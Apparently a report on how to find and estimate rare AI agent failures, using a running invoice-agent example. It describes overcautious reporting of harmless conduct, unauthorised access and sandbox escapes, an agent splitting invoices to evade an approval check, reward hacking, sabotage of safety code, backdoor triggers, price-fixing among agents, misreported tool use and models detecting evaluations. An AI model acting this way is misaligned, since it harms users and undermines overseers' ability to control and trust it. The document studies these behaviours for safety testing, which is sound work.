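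Unexpected behaviour can go unnoticed in test records for months. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider scan that followed. A first pass over 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

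### Access, time and room to explore

Open-ended testing starts without a chosen behaviour, so what it finds depends heavily on who does it. A developer's staff know how they trained the model and can use versions without safeguards. But a credit controller who has spent years hearing excuses for late payment would try things on the invoice agent that software engineers wouldn't think of.

What testers can find also depends on their access. Those who can only send messages see what a customer sees, while those who can also read the model's written reasoning may notice an odd plan that it never carried out. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and could read its reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. But METR was assessing only the model's ability to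 do AI research, and ran only a few tests of its own. Planned work can easily fill ten days, leaving little time to look for unexpected behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, METR again worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before publication.

Reviewers who see only documents are in an even weaker position. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers could criticise the argument, but they could not test the model in a situation that Anthropic had not considered.

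Testers also need permission to depart from the test plan. For example, a tester checking how the invoice agent answers suppliers who are waiting for money might notice the words "as we agreed by phone" in an email, although the agent has no phone. The email passes because it is polite and gives the right payment date, and a tester with 60 emails to grade that day will move on. A tester with two free afternoons can send the agent the same complaint 50 times, then change the supplier, the amount and the deadline one at a time. They might find that the agent invents a phone call in six attempts out of 50 when a payment is more than 30 days late, and never otherwise.

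That is enough for an entry in the risk register. The tester writes down what the agent did, under what conditions, and how many times in how many attempts, and attaches the transcripts. Somebody from procurement then works out how the behaviour could do serious damage. For example, a supplier might produce the email in court as proof that the company agreed to a higher price. The entry also needs an owner, who repeats the test whenever the model changes.

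A striking transcript can be misleading. Anthropic's researchers suggest asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave there as it did in the test. They also warn against reading too much into differences in failure rates between models, because testers may not have found the version of the situation that each model handles worst.

During outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it as low severity. That rating applies to what happened in the test. A risk register should record how bad the same behaviour could be elsewhere, such as on a computer where the neighbouring files contain suppliers' bank details.

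Tests that give an agent enough freedom to behave unexpectedly can also harm people while they run. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most work only after tightening control of internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering its test design.

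### Automated exploration

A person can read perhaps a few dozen long conversations a day. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model explores the behaviour of another. A run has five steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore.
2. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a scene. It writes the target model's instructions, plays the people who talk to it and makes up the results of any tools it uses.
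3. The target responds and the auditor adapts. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

A seed for the invoice agent could reuse the war game's Friday deadline for overdue invoices and add that the payment system has stopped working. The auditor could play a supplier who threatens to sue and a manager who never replies. Anthropic says trying an idea like this takes only minutes of a researcher's time.

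The first demonstration of Petri used 111 seeds on 14 leading models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reports that Petri identified problems with every model. Models sometimes tried to report an employer for plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. An invoice agent with the same tendency might report an honest supplier to the tax authorities because the supplier's invoices resemble those in stories about fraud, a risk that a finance team would be unlikely to list unprompted.

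Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January and measures to make scenarios more realistic. That spring, the automated audit of Claude Mythos Preview ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, or about two per scenario, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the safety document published with a model). If a behaviour appears in 1% of runs of a scenario, two sessions have a 2% chance of showing it. A broad audit is therefore good at finding how a model usually reacts to unusual situations, but it is likely to miss rare reactions to ordinary ones.

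Developers can use Petri for a broad search and then Bloom for a deeper one. Bloom generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour and works with the third version of Petri, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*. That version was released in May 2026, when Anthropic handed Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

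Judge models make mistakes. When Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025, its researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the second best judge's had 0.75, so even good judges put some transcripts in the wrong order.

When a behaviour is rare, a judge with a small error rate can still flag more false cases than real ones. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains the behaviour, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the ordinary ones. In 10,000 transcripts, it will flag nine real cases and about 200 false ones. This still greatly reduces the work, because people can read 209 transcripts instead of 10,000, but the judge's count greatly overstates how often the behaviour occurs.

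A behaviour missing from the judge's scoring list is a more serious problem for outlier risks, because the transcript may get a low score and nobody may read it. The people who write the seeds also limit where the auditor starts. A company can partly address this by also asking the judge an open question, such as what in the transcript would most surprise the agent's owner, and by reading a random sample of low-scoring transcripts.

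### Long tasks, several agents and real traffic

Some behaviour appears only after hours or weeks of work. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Every model had runs in which its behaviour broke down, often after it misread a delivery date. In one run, the model declared the business closed, saw that the fee was still leaving its account and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Today's models are far more capable than those in the study, but the design is still useful because testing the invoice agent on one bill at a time cannot show how a small misunderstanding in the second week might affect what it does in the tenth.

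Testing several agents together reveals behaviour that a single agent cannot show. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, later had agents compete as rival vending businesses, and reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited its competitors to fix prices. The invoice company could let its agent exchange 300 emails with another agent playing a supplier, then compare the terms in the first and last messages. That comparison would show the gradual drift that is hard to find in a HAZOP.

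Testers can also replay real traffic instead of inventing situations. They take past conversations, remove personal details, cut each one off before the model's reply and have a new model write that reply. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers who used this method reported that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. Because the requests come from ordinary users, replay can uncover behaviour that testers might not have thought to look for.

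Replaying past traffic is harder with agents. If the new model checks a supplier's address where the old one scheduled a payment, the recorded tool results no longer apply, and software must simulate the results from then on. Past traffic also contains only situations that have already occurred, so replaying it would not test how the model handles next year's change of bank.

### Emergent misalignment, a surprise from narrow training

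The best-known example of unexpected behaviour comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without disclosing it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

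On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice to a user who was merely bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A later version of the work in *Nature* (2026) reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests to say the user needed it for a computer security class. That model gave almost no misaligned answers. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

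Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the effect is not limited to code. They produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found patterns of internal activity that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. On this account, a model can fit the bad examples by shifting towards a character who would write them, and it then answers every other question as that character. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

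*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in Anthropic's own training tasks. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks later sabotaged code for safety research in 12% of attempts. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This fits the control experiment with the security class.

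Asking GPT-4o twenty open questions would probably have revealed the effect. If 20% of answers are misaligned, twenty questions have a 99% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer, and even at a rate of 6% the chance is 71%. By contrast, a coding benchmark would have measured only the code, and a security scan would have found only the holes that the researchers had put there on purpose. A test of whether the model refuses harmful requests would have looked close to normal, because it still refused nearly all of them. Asking open questions takes little effort, but few people would think to ask a coding model about unrelated topics such as ruling the world.

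Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request, which made its misalignment much harder to detect. It gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1% of the time otherwise, so even 1,000 open questions without the marker would have had at most a 63% chance of producing a misaligned answer. Testing the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini instead might also have given false reassurance, since it showed almost no effect.

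The invoice company could run into this without training on insecure code. To make its rented model sound like the accounts department, it might fine-tune the model on 6,000 old emails, including many in which staff told suppliers that a payment "went out yesterday" when it had not. Nobody has measured how those emails would affect the model, so the company should test the fine-tuned model on subjects unrelated to invoices and compare its answers with those of the model before fine-tuning.

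### When models recognise the test

All of these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. In the work behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI found that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. A Chinese news report on the same findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

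During its audits, Anthropic examines a model's internal activity to see whether the model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A risk assessor most needs to know how far this awareness changes behaviour, and in which direction, but cheema (2026) complains in the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of either.

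A simple formula shows why. If a model recognises a share p of the tests, misbehaves at rate a when it does and at rate b when it doesn't, the tests will show

observed rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose the model recognises 96% of test runs as tests (p), never misbehaves in those runs (a = 0), and misbehaves in half of the others (b = 50%). The tests would show misbehaviour in 2% of runs, although the model would misbehave in half of its runs in real use. Only about four in every hundred test runs show how the model would behave in real use, so a series of tests without a failure is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. The values of a and b are invented, and if they were equal, recognition would not distort the test results.

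This matters for reading Anthropic's own results. The company tested how often models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. The rates, which Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, fell sharply after Mythos 5:

| Model | Scenarios with out-of-bounds access |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
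| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall could be due to better training or better recognition of tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. When Anthropic and AISI investigated the hacking exercise, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because those models noticed the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

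Experiments have not settled how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic has found that reducing test awareness increases misbehaviour in some Claude models, while in some other models lower awareness went with less worrying behaviour. In another study, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code instead of letting it make them up. Simulated sessions were then judged more realistic in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which the target cheated on its tasks did not change significantly. UK AISI has also built a more realistic version of Petri, which simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company.

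Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model appears to think the situation is unreal. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the hacking exercise and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can do real damage, so the researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

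### Testing a rented model in its own workflow

The invoice company can't inspect the model's internals or remove its safeguards, and it may not see all of the model's reasoning. But it has its own invoices, approval rules and correspondence, which the developer lacks. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns businesses that a vendor's test results may not fully predict how a model behaves in their own systems, and notes that inconsistent data can reveal a test. A copy of the real supplier records will look more convincing than a file with placeholder names such as "Test Supplier 1".

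The company would first build a copy of the workflow that cannot make payments or send external emails. It should check this by attempting both from the copy, since the four incidents that Anthropic found began with a test environment that somebody had connected to the internet by mistake. It can then run last month's 200,000 invoices through the copy.

Comparing the final payments with the real ones would catch wrong amounts. To find more unusual behaviour, staff can look at the order of the agent's actions. Suppose a dozen sequences, such as "read invoice, match order, schedule payment", account for 99.5% of the month's invoices. The other 0.5% comes to 1,000 invoices, which one person could review in about 33 hours at two minutes each. They might include one for which the agent created a second record for an existing supplier. Staff can find this behaviour without having predicted it,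 because they only need to notice that the sequence is uncommon.

Next, the staff can test the agent under harder conditions. They might release a two-month backlog at once, restart the agent halfway through a payment run, make the accounting software return an error, or give the agent conflicting instructions from two managers. Petri works on any language model, so they can also turn scenarios from their workshops into seeds. Petri's latest version can use the agent's actual instructions and surrounding software. When the developer announces a new model version, the company can run the same invoices through both versions and read the cases where they acted differently.

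A single accounts department could do most of this in a few weeks. Planting a few faults in the copy would show how much its readers overlook. The month's replay would still miss many rare behaviours. For example, a behaviour that occurs on one invoice in a million has only an 18% chance of appearing in it.

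## Estimating the rate of a behaviour that tests have not shown

A failure that never appears in a large set of tests may still exist, but it can't be very common. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on its rate. This limit is often too high to be reassuring, so researchers have developed methods that estimate much lower rates from a manageable number of tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose the invoice agent fails on each invoice with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely, so the company can rule out any value of p that gives a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value it can't rule out satisfies

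(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If the company runs 10,000 tests and all of them pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. At 200,000 invoices a month, that still allows up to 60 expected failures a month. Lowering the bound to 1 in 200,000, or one expected failure a month, takes about 600,000 tests with no failures, which is equal to three months of invoices.

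The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the true rate may be zero. But if the true rate were 0.03%, about one in twenty sets of 10,000 tests would still show no failures. A company that wants 99% confidence would divide 4.6, instead of 3, by the number of tests. If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the 95% bound rises only from 0.03% to about 0.047%, a smaller difference than the two results might suggest.

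### Tests that resemble each other

Few test teams write 10,000 separate tests. They are more likely to write 100 prompts and make 100 variants of each by changing names, dates and amounts. If the agent handles one variant of a prompt correctly, it will probably handle most of the others too, so the later variants add less information.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the result of one variant reveals nothing about the others in its family, and 1 if the whole family always passes or fails together. With m variants in each family, the tests are worth roughly

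total tests ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 tests are worth 10,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 198. The bound rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%, which allows 3,000 failures a month instead of 60.

The ρ of 0.5 is an assumption, and the company cannot check it if every test passes, because a correlation cannot be calculated from results that don't vary. The same 10,000 passes are consistent with any ρ from 0, which gives a bound of 0.03%, to 1, which gives a bound of about 3%. The company could roughly estimate ρ from an older or weaker model that fails some of the tests, though the new model may fail in a different pattern.

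Failures do cluster in practice. For *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of their school maths problem templates by changing the names and numbers. In the most extreme cases, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. On a problem asking how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue, 82% of one model's failures came when the blue fraction was 2/7. A tester who changed only the juggler's name could have recorded thousands of passes without ever testing that fraction.

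The same thing could happen to the invoice company if it varied the supplier, amount and date in every test but always used dollars. Kim and colleagues' results make a value of zero for ρ hard to defend, but they don't supply a value for the company, because the study covered small models and reported only the cases with enough failures to analyse.

### Counting failures in replayed conversations

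Replaying real traffic avoids the need for invented variants, and OpenAI has checked how well it predicts failure rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old ChatGPT conversations with new models, counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the resulting forecasts with the rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

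When a behaviour did not appear at all, they estimated its rate as (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1) instead of zero, where K is the number of failures and N the number of conversations. For the invoice company's 10,000 clean tests, the formula gives 0.005%, or ten failures a month. This is a point estimate, so it is lower than the 95% upper bound of 60 failures a month.

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The invoice company should therefore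 worry at least as much about whether its test copy behaves like the real accounting system as about whether last month's invoices are out of date.

A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was about as accurate as replay on average. Replay was better mainly when a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. These cases matter most for outlier risks, because an unchanged rate is a poor forecast for a behaviour that a new model introduces.

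Counting still cannot measure rates below a certain level, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages for these experiments.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

An agent can pass a test on a query that would occasionally make it fail. If it does something disastrous once in 10,000 replies to the same email, a single test will almost certainly miss it, but that email is still riskier than one that never causes trouble. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in risk between queries to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries.

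For each query, researchers measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the behaviour. They can sample many replies and count how many show it, but this takes a lot of compute. A method that takes less is to choose one specific harmful reply and calculate its probability directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so multiplying the probabilities of each token in the reply gives the probability of the whole reply. This method can measure a chance of one in a hundred million without any failure occurring, but it does not count other wordings of the same harmful reply.

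They then convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries above a given score, then

ln S = a × score + b

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to rarer, riskier queries.

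Suppose the invoice company tests 1,000 supplier emails in this way for unauthorised changes to bank details. A line through two points is enough to show the method.

| Share of emails at least this risky | Chance that the agent fails on such an email | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

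Written as powers of ten, the chances are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. The exponent halves at each step, so the scores lie on a straight line. If this pattern continues and the company receives 200,000 such emails a month, it should expect about 1.1 failures a month, even though an ordinary test of the same 1,000 emails would almost certainly have shown none.

About 99% of that forecast comes from emails riskier than any the company tested, so the forecast depends heavily on the slope of the line. If the riskiest tested email had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would fall to about one failure every eight months.

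Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

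They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply among up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. If the invoice company's forecast were off by that much, the true rate could be as low as one failure in 18 months or as high as 22 a month. That range is too wide for setting a budget, but a company whose tests showed no failures can still use the forecast as a warning not to expect a year without any.

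The fit depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can change the forecast considerably. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test set, and the researchers assumed that both contained the same mix of queries. They argue that the line could extend to billions of queries, but have not checked it at that scale.

### Importance sampling

Another way to estimate a rare failure is to make it common on purpose and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Researchers alter a model so that it misbehaves often, draw replies from the altered model, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

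estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Here k is the number of replies, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of reply x under the original and altered models, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the altered model writes a disastrous email half the time, and each of those emails is 50,000 times less likely under the original model. Out of 1,000 replies from the altered model, about 500 are disastrous, and each is given a weight of 1/50,000. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore 500 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 100,000 replies on average to find one case.

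Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful questions. When the model gave its single most likely answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers asked each question 10,000 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. To estimate the chance of harmful answers from fewer replies, they altered models by adding a pattern associated with unsafe replies to their internal activity, then used importance sampling. This matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

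Researchers can estimate the rates of much rarer events in small models. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model to favour the failure, without needing an initial example of it. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, at rates between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. In tests on GPT-2 with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The largest model in the study had about 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the models that companies now rent.

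Importance sampling can underestimate a failure rate without any visible sign. If the original model can fail in two ways and the altered model almost never fails in the second way, the estimate will usually leave out failures of the second kind. A hundred repeated estimates might agree closely even though all of them are too low.

These methods also require access to the model's weights, which the invoice company doesn't have. It could instead alter the mix of test invoices, as Kim and colleagues did with their maths problems. Their procedure starts with random versions, finds the values that appear in failures, tests those values more often and weights the results to correct for the extra testing. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing. But it needs failures to identify those values, so it can't choose any if the first rounds are all clean.

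### Using a model's internal activity

Much of this research follows *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which defined the task of low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to estimate by random sampling.

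"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares methods for estimating how often random text would make a chosen token a model's top prediction. It uses tiny models of one, two and four layers. The true rates, measured by running about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate them.

One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Another group instead recorded the model's internal activity just before the output, split each record into two parts, and recombined parts from different records as though they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the token even if none of the real inputs did.

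Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than the approach based on internal activity, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in internal activity because some failures may be nearly impossible to find by search. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Searching would not find an input that produces a particular output, but one could still estimate the probability of that output by treating the scrambled results as random.

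Wu and Hilton corrected each method's results using the true rates, which a company would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this correction. The search methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining the records tended to give estimates that were too high. The paper's own method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older recombination method scored better because it tended to overestimate. A company deciding whether to investigate a possible catastrophe may sensibly prefer overestimates.

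The newer method uses splitting, a technique that reaches a rare event in steps. It finds the cases closest to failure, searches around them for cases that are closer still, and repeats. The estimated rate is the product of the fractions of cases that pass each step. If a tenth of the cases pass at each of five steps, the estimate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, although no step required finding anything rarer than one in ten.

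*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to models that the researchers can only send prompts to, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It estimates how often prompts cause extremely long answers, in some cases from as few as 200 tests. Such a method needs a scale of severity with intermediate values, so it does not work for a failure that has no milder version. The invoice company could use the number of supplier records that the agent changes in one run, and look for runs that change three records, then ten, then fifty.

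Eshra and colleagues also took their prompts from a mathematical procedure that picks tokens using another model's vocabulary, not from real users. They therefore warn against treating their figures as rates in actual use. The figures are useful for comparing two models under the same conditions, but the company can't use them to estimate how many failures to expect in March.

Splitting can also work within a single reply. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a model partway through many replies, copy the replies that seem to be heading towards failure and drop some of the others. They weight the replies so that the estimate remains correct on average. In one test on a small story-writing model, the average estimate from their best version over 40 runs was within 1% of the reference rate. But the estimates varied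 between runs by more than the rate itself, and the reference rate came from only 13 failures in about a million samples. The test is therefore good evidence that the method finds the right order of magnitude, but not that it is accurate to 1%.

### When the estimates stop applying

Each of these estimates applies only to one model, one mix of inputs and one definition of failure. A company that changes its accounting software or starts buying from another country changes the mix of invoices. Its 600,000 tests without a failure then give an upper bound on the failure rate only for the old mix.

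An attacker deliberately changes the mix of inputs. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword harmful questions without trying to trick the model under test. For one question, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%. If a fraudster found an email that worked on the invoice agent 28% of the time, sending it five times would give an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. The average failure rate over all suppliers' emails could still be tiny, because hardly any honest supplier would write that email.

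When the developer updates the model, the company can't simply combine the old test results with the new ones. Misbehaviour rates may drift even for a single model. Williams and colleagues found that these rates often varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this.

The estimates also cover only failures that the tests can recognise. If the checks catch a share s of failures, the rule of three becomes

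p ≈ 3/(s × n)

With 10,000 clean tests and checks that catch half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%. If nobody has defined a behaviour as a failure, the checks may miss every instance of it. In that case s is zero, and no number of clean tests gives a bound. The company may learn just as little from tests that the model recognises as tests.

Organisations can partly prepare for a later change in what counts as a failure by keeping their test records. If the company decides next year that inventing a phone call is a failure, it can search the old replies for invented calls and calculate a new bound. This is harder with importance sampling, because a model altered to produce one kind of failure may rarely produce another. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after generating their samples, two methods of this type gave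 rates about 60% too low, while most versions of their own method stayed within about 2%.

### From a failure rate to the likelihood of a harm

A risk register needs the likelihood of a harm in a stated period, and a failure rate per invoice is only one part of that. If N is the number of invoices in a year, r is the failure rate, and c is the chance that a failure gets past every safeguard and causes serious harm, then for independent failures

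likelihood of harm in a year = 1 − (1 − r × c)^N

At the 0.03% bound, the company's 2.4 million invoices could produce up to 720 failures a year. If one failure in 100,000 causes serious harm, the likelihood of serious harm is about 0.7% a year. If one in 1,000 does, it is about 51%. The company cannot estimate c, the share of failures that cause serious harm, by testing the model alone, because c depends partly on whether the bank compares names with account numbers and whether anyone reads suppliers' complaints. Reducing c may be cheaper than running another 590,000 tests.

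The formula also assumes that each invoice fails independently of the others. But a harm such as a month of misdirected payments may come from a faulty model update that affects every invoice at once. In that case, each update counts as one trial, even if 10,000 invoices are processed after it. After 12 clean updates, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one is faulty is still about 22%. Bringing it below 5% would take 59 clean updates in a row, or nearly five years at one a month.

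## Learning from incidents, near misses and monitoring

The invoice company cannot wait nearly five years for 59 clean updates before it lets the agent pay anyone, so it will have to discover some outlier risks from incidents and near misses while the agent is working.

### Sorting what fits no category

Once a week, somebody checks the agent's logs, suppliers' complaints, staff reports and incidents at other organisations against the risk register. Most items will match an existing entry, such as a misread amount, and only add to its count. Items that match nothing are the most useful for finding outlier risks, but they are easy to lose under a heading such as "other".

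Suppose a clerk finds a note in a shared folder that the agent wrote for its own later use. The note says that invoices above $5,000 wait for a manager's approval, but suppliers get paid the same day if they split the bill in two. Every payment so far has been correct and nobody has complained. A clerk in a hurry might file this under "late approvals", even though the agent has found a way around the main check on its spending.

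Someone then has to investigate the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) borrows from accident investigation the idea of a chain of causes, running from an organisation's habits to an individual mistake. For an agent, investigators look at its training and design, the conditions around it, and errors in how it handled the task. For example, the model's training may have rewarded finishing tasks above almost everything else, and the approving manager may have been on leave with forty invoices waiting. The company can arrange cover for the manager, but it needs the developer's help to learn about the training.

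Finally, the company amends the register. The team could write the entry as "agent avoids an approval rule" and list the rules it could avoid, because an entry for "split invoices" would not cover other limits the agent might evade. The team should also search the old logs to find out when the behaviour began.

When there are too many logs for people to read, a language model can do the first reading. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI's models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, judged whether ChatGPT had caused it, and grouped the failures into themes, without being given a list of failures to look for. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted whole rows of data. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to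 break OpenAI's written rules for its models. Searching for worsening mood is therefore a useful way to choose what to read first, but it will tend to miss failures that please people, such as an AI agent overpaying a supplier.

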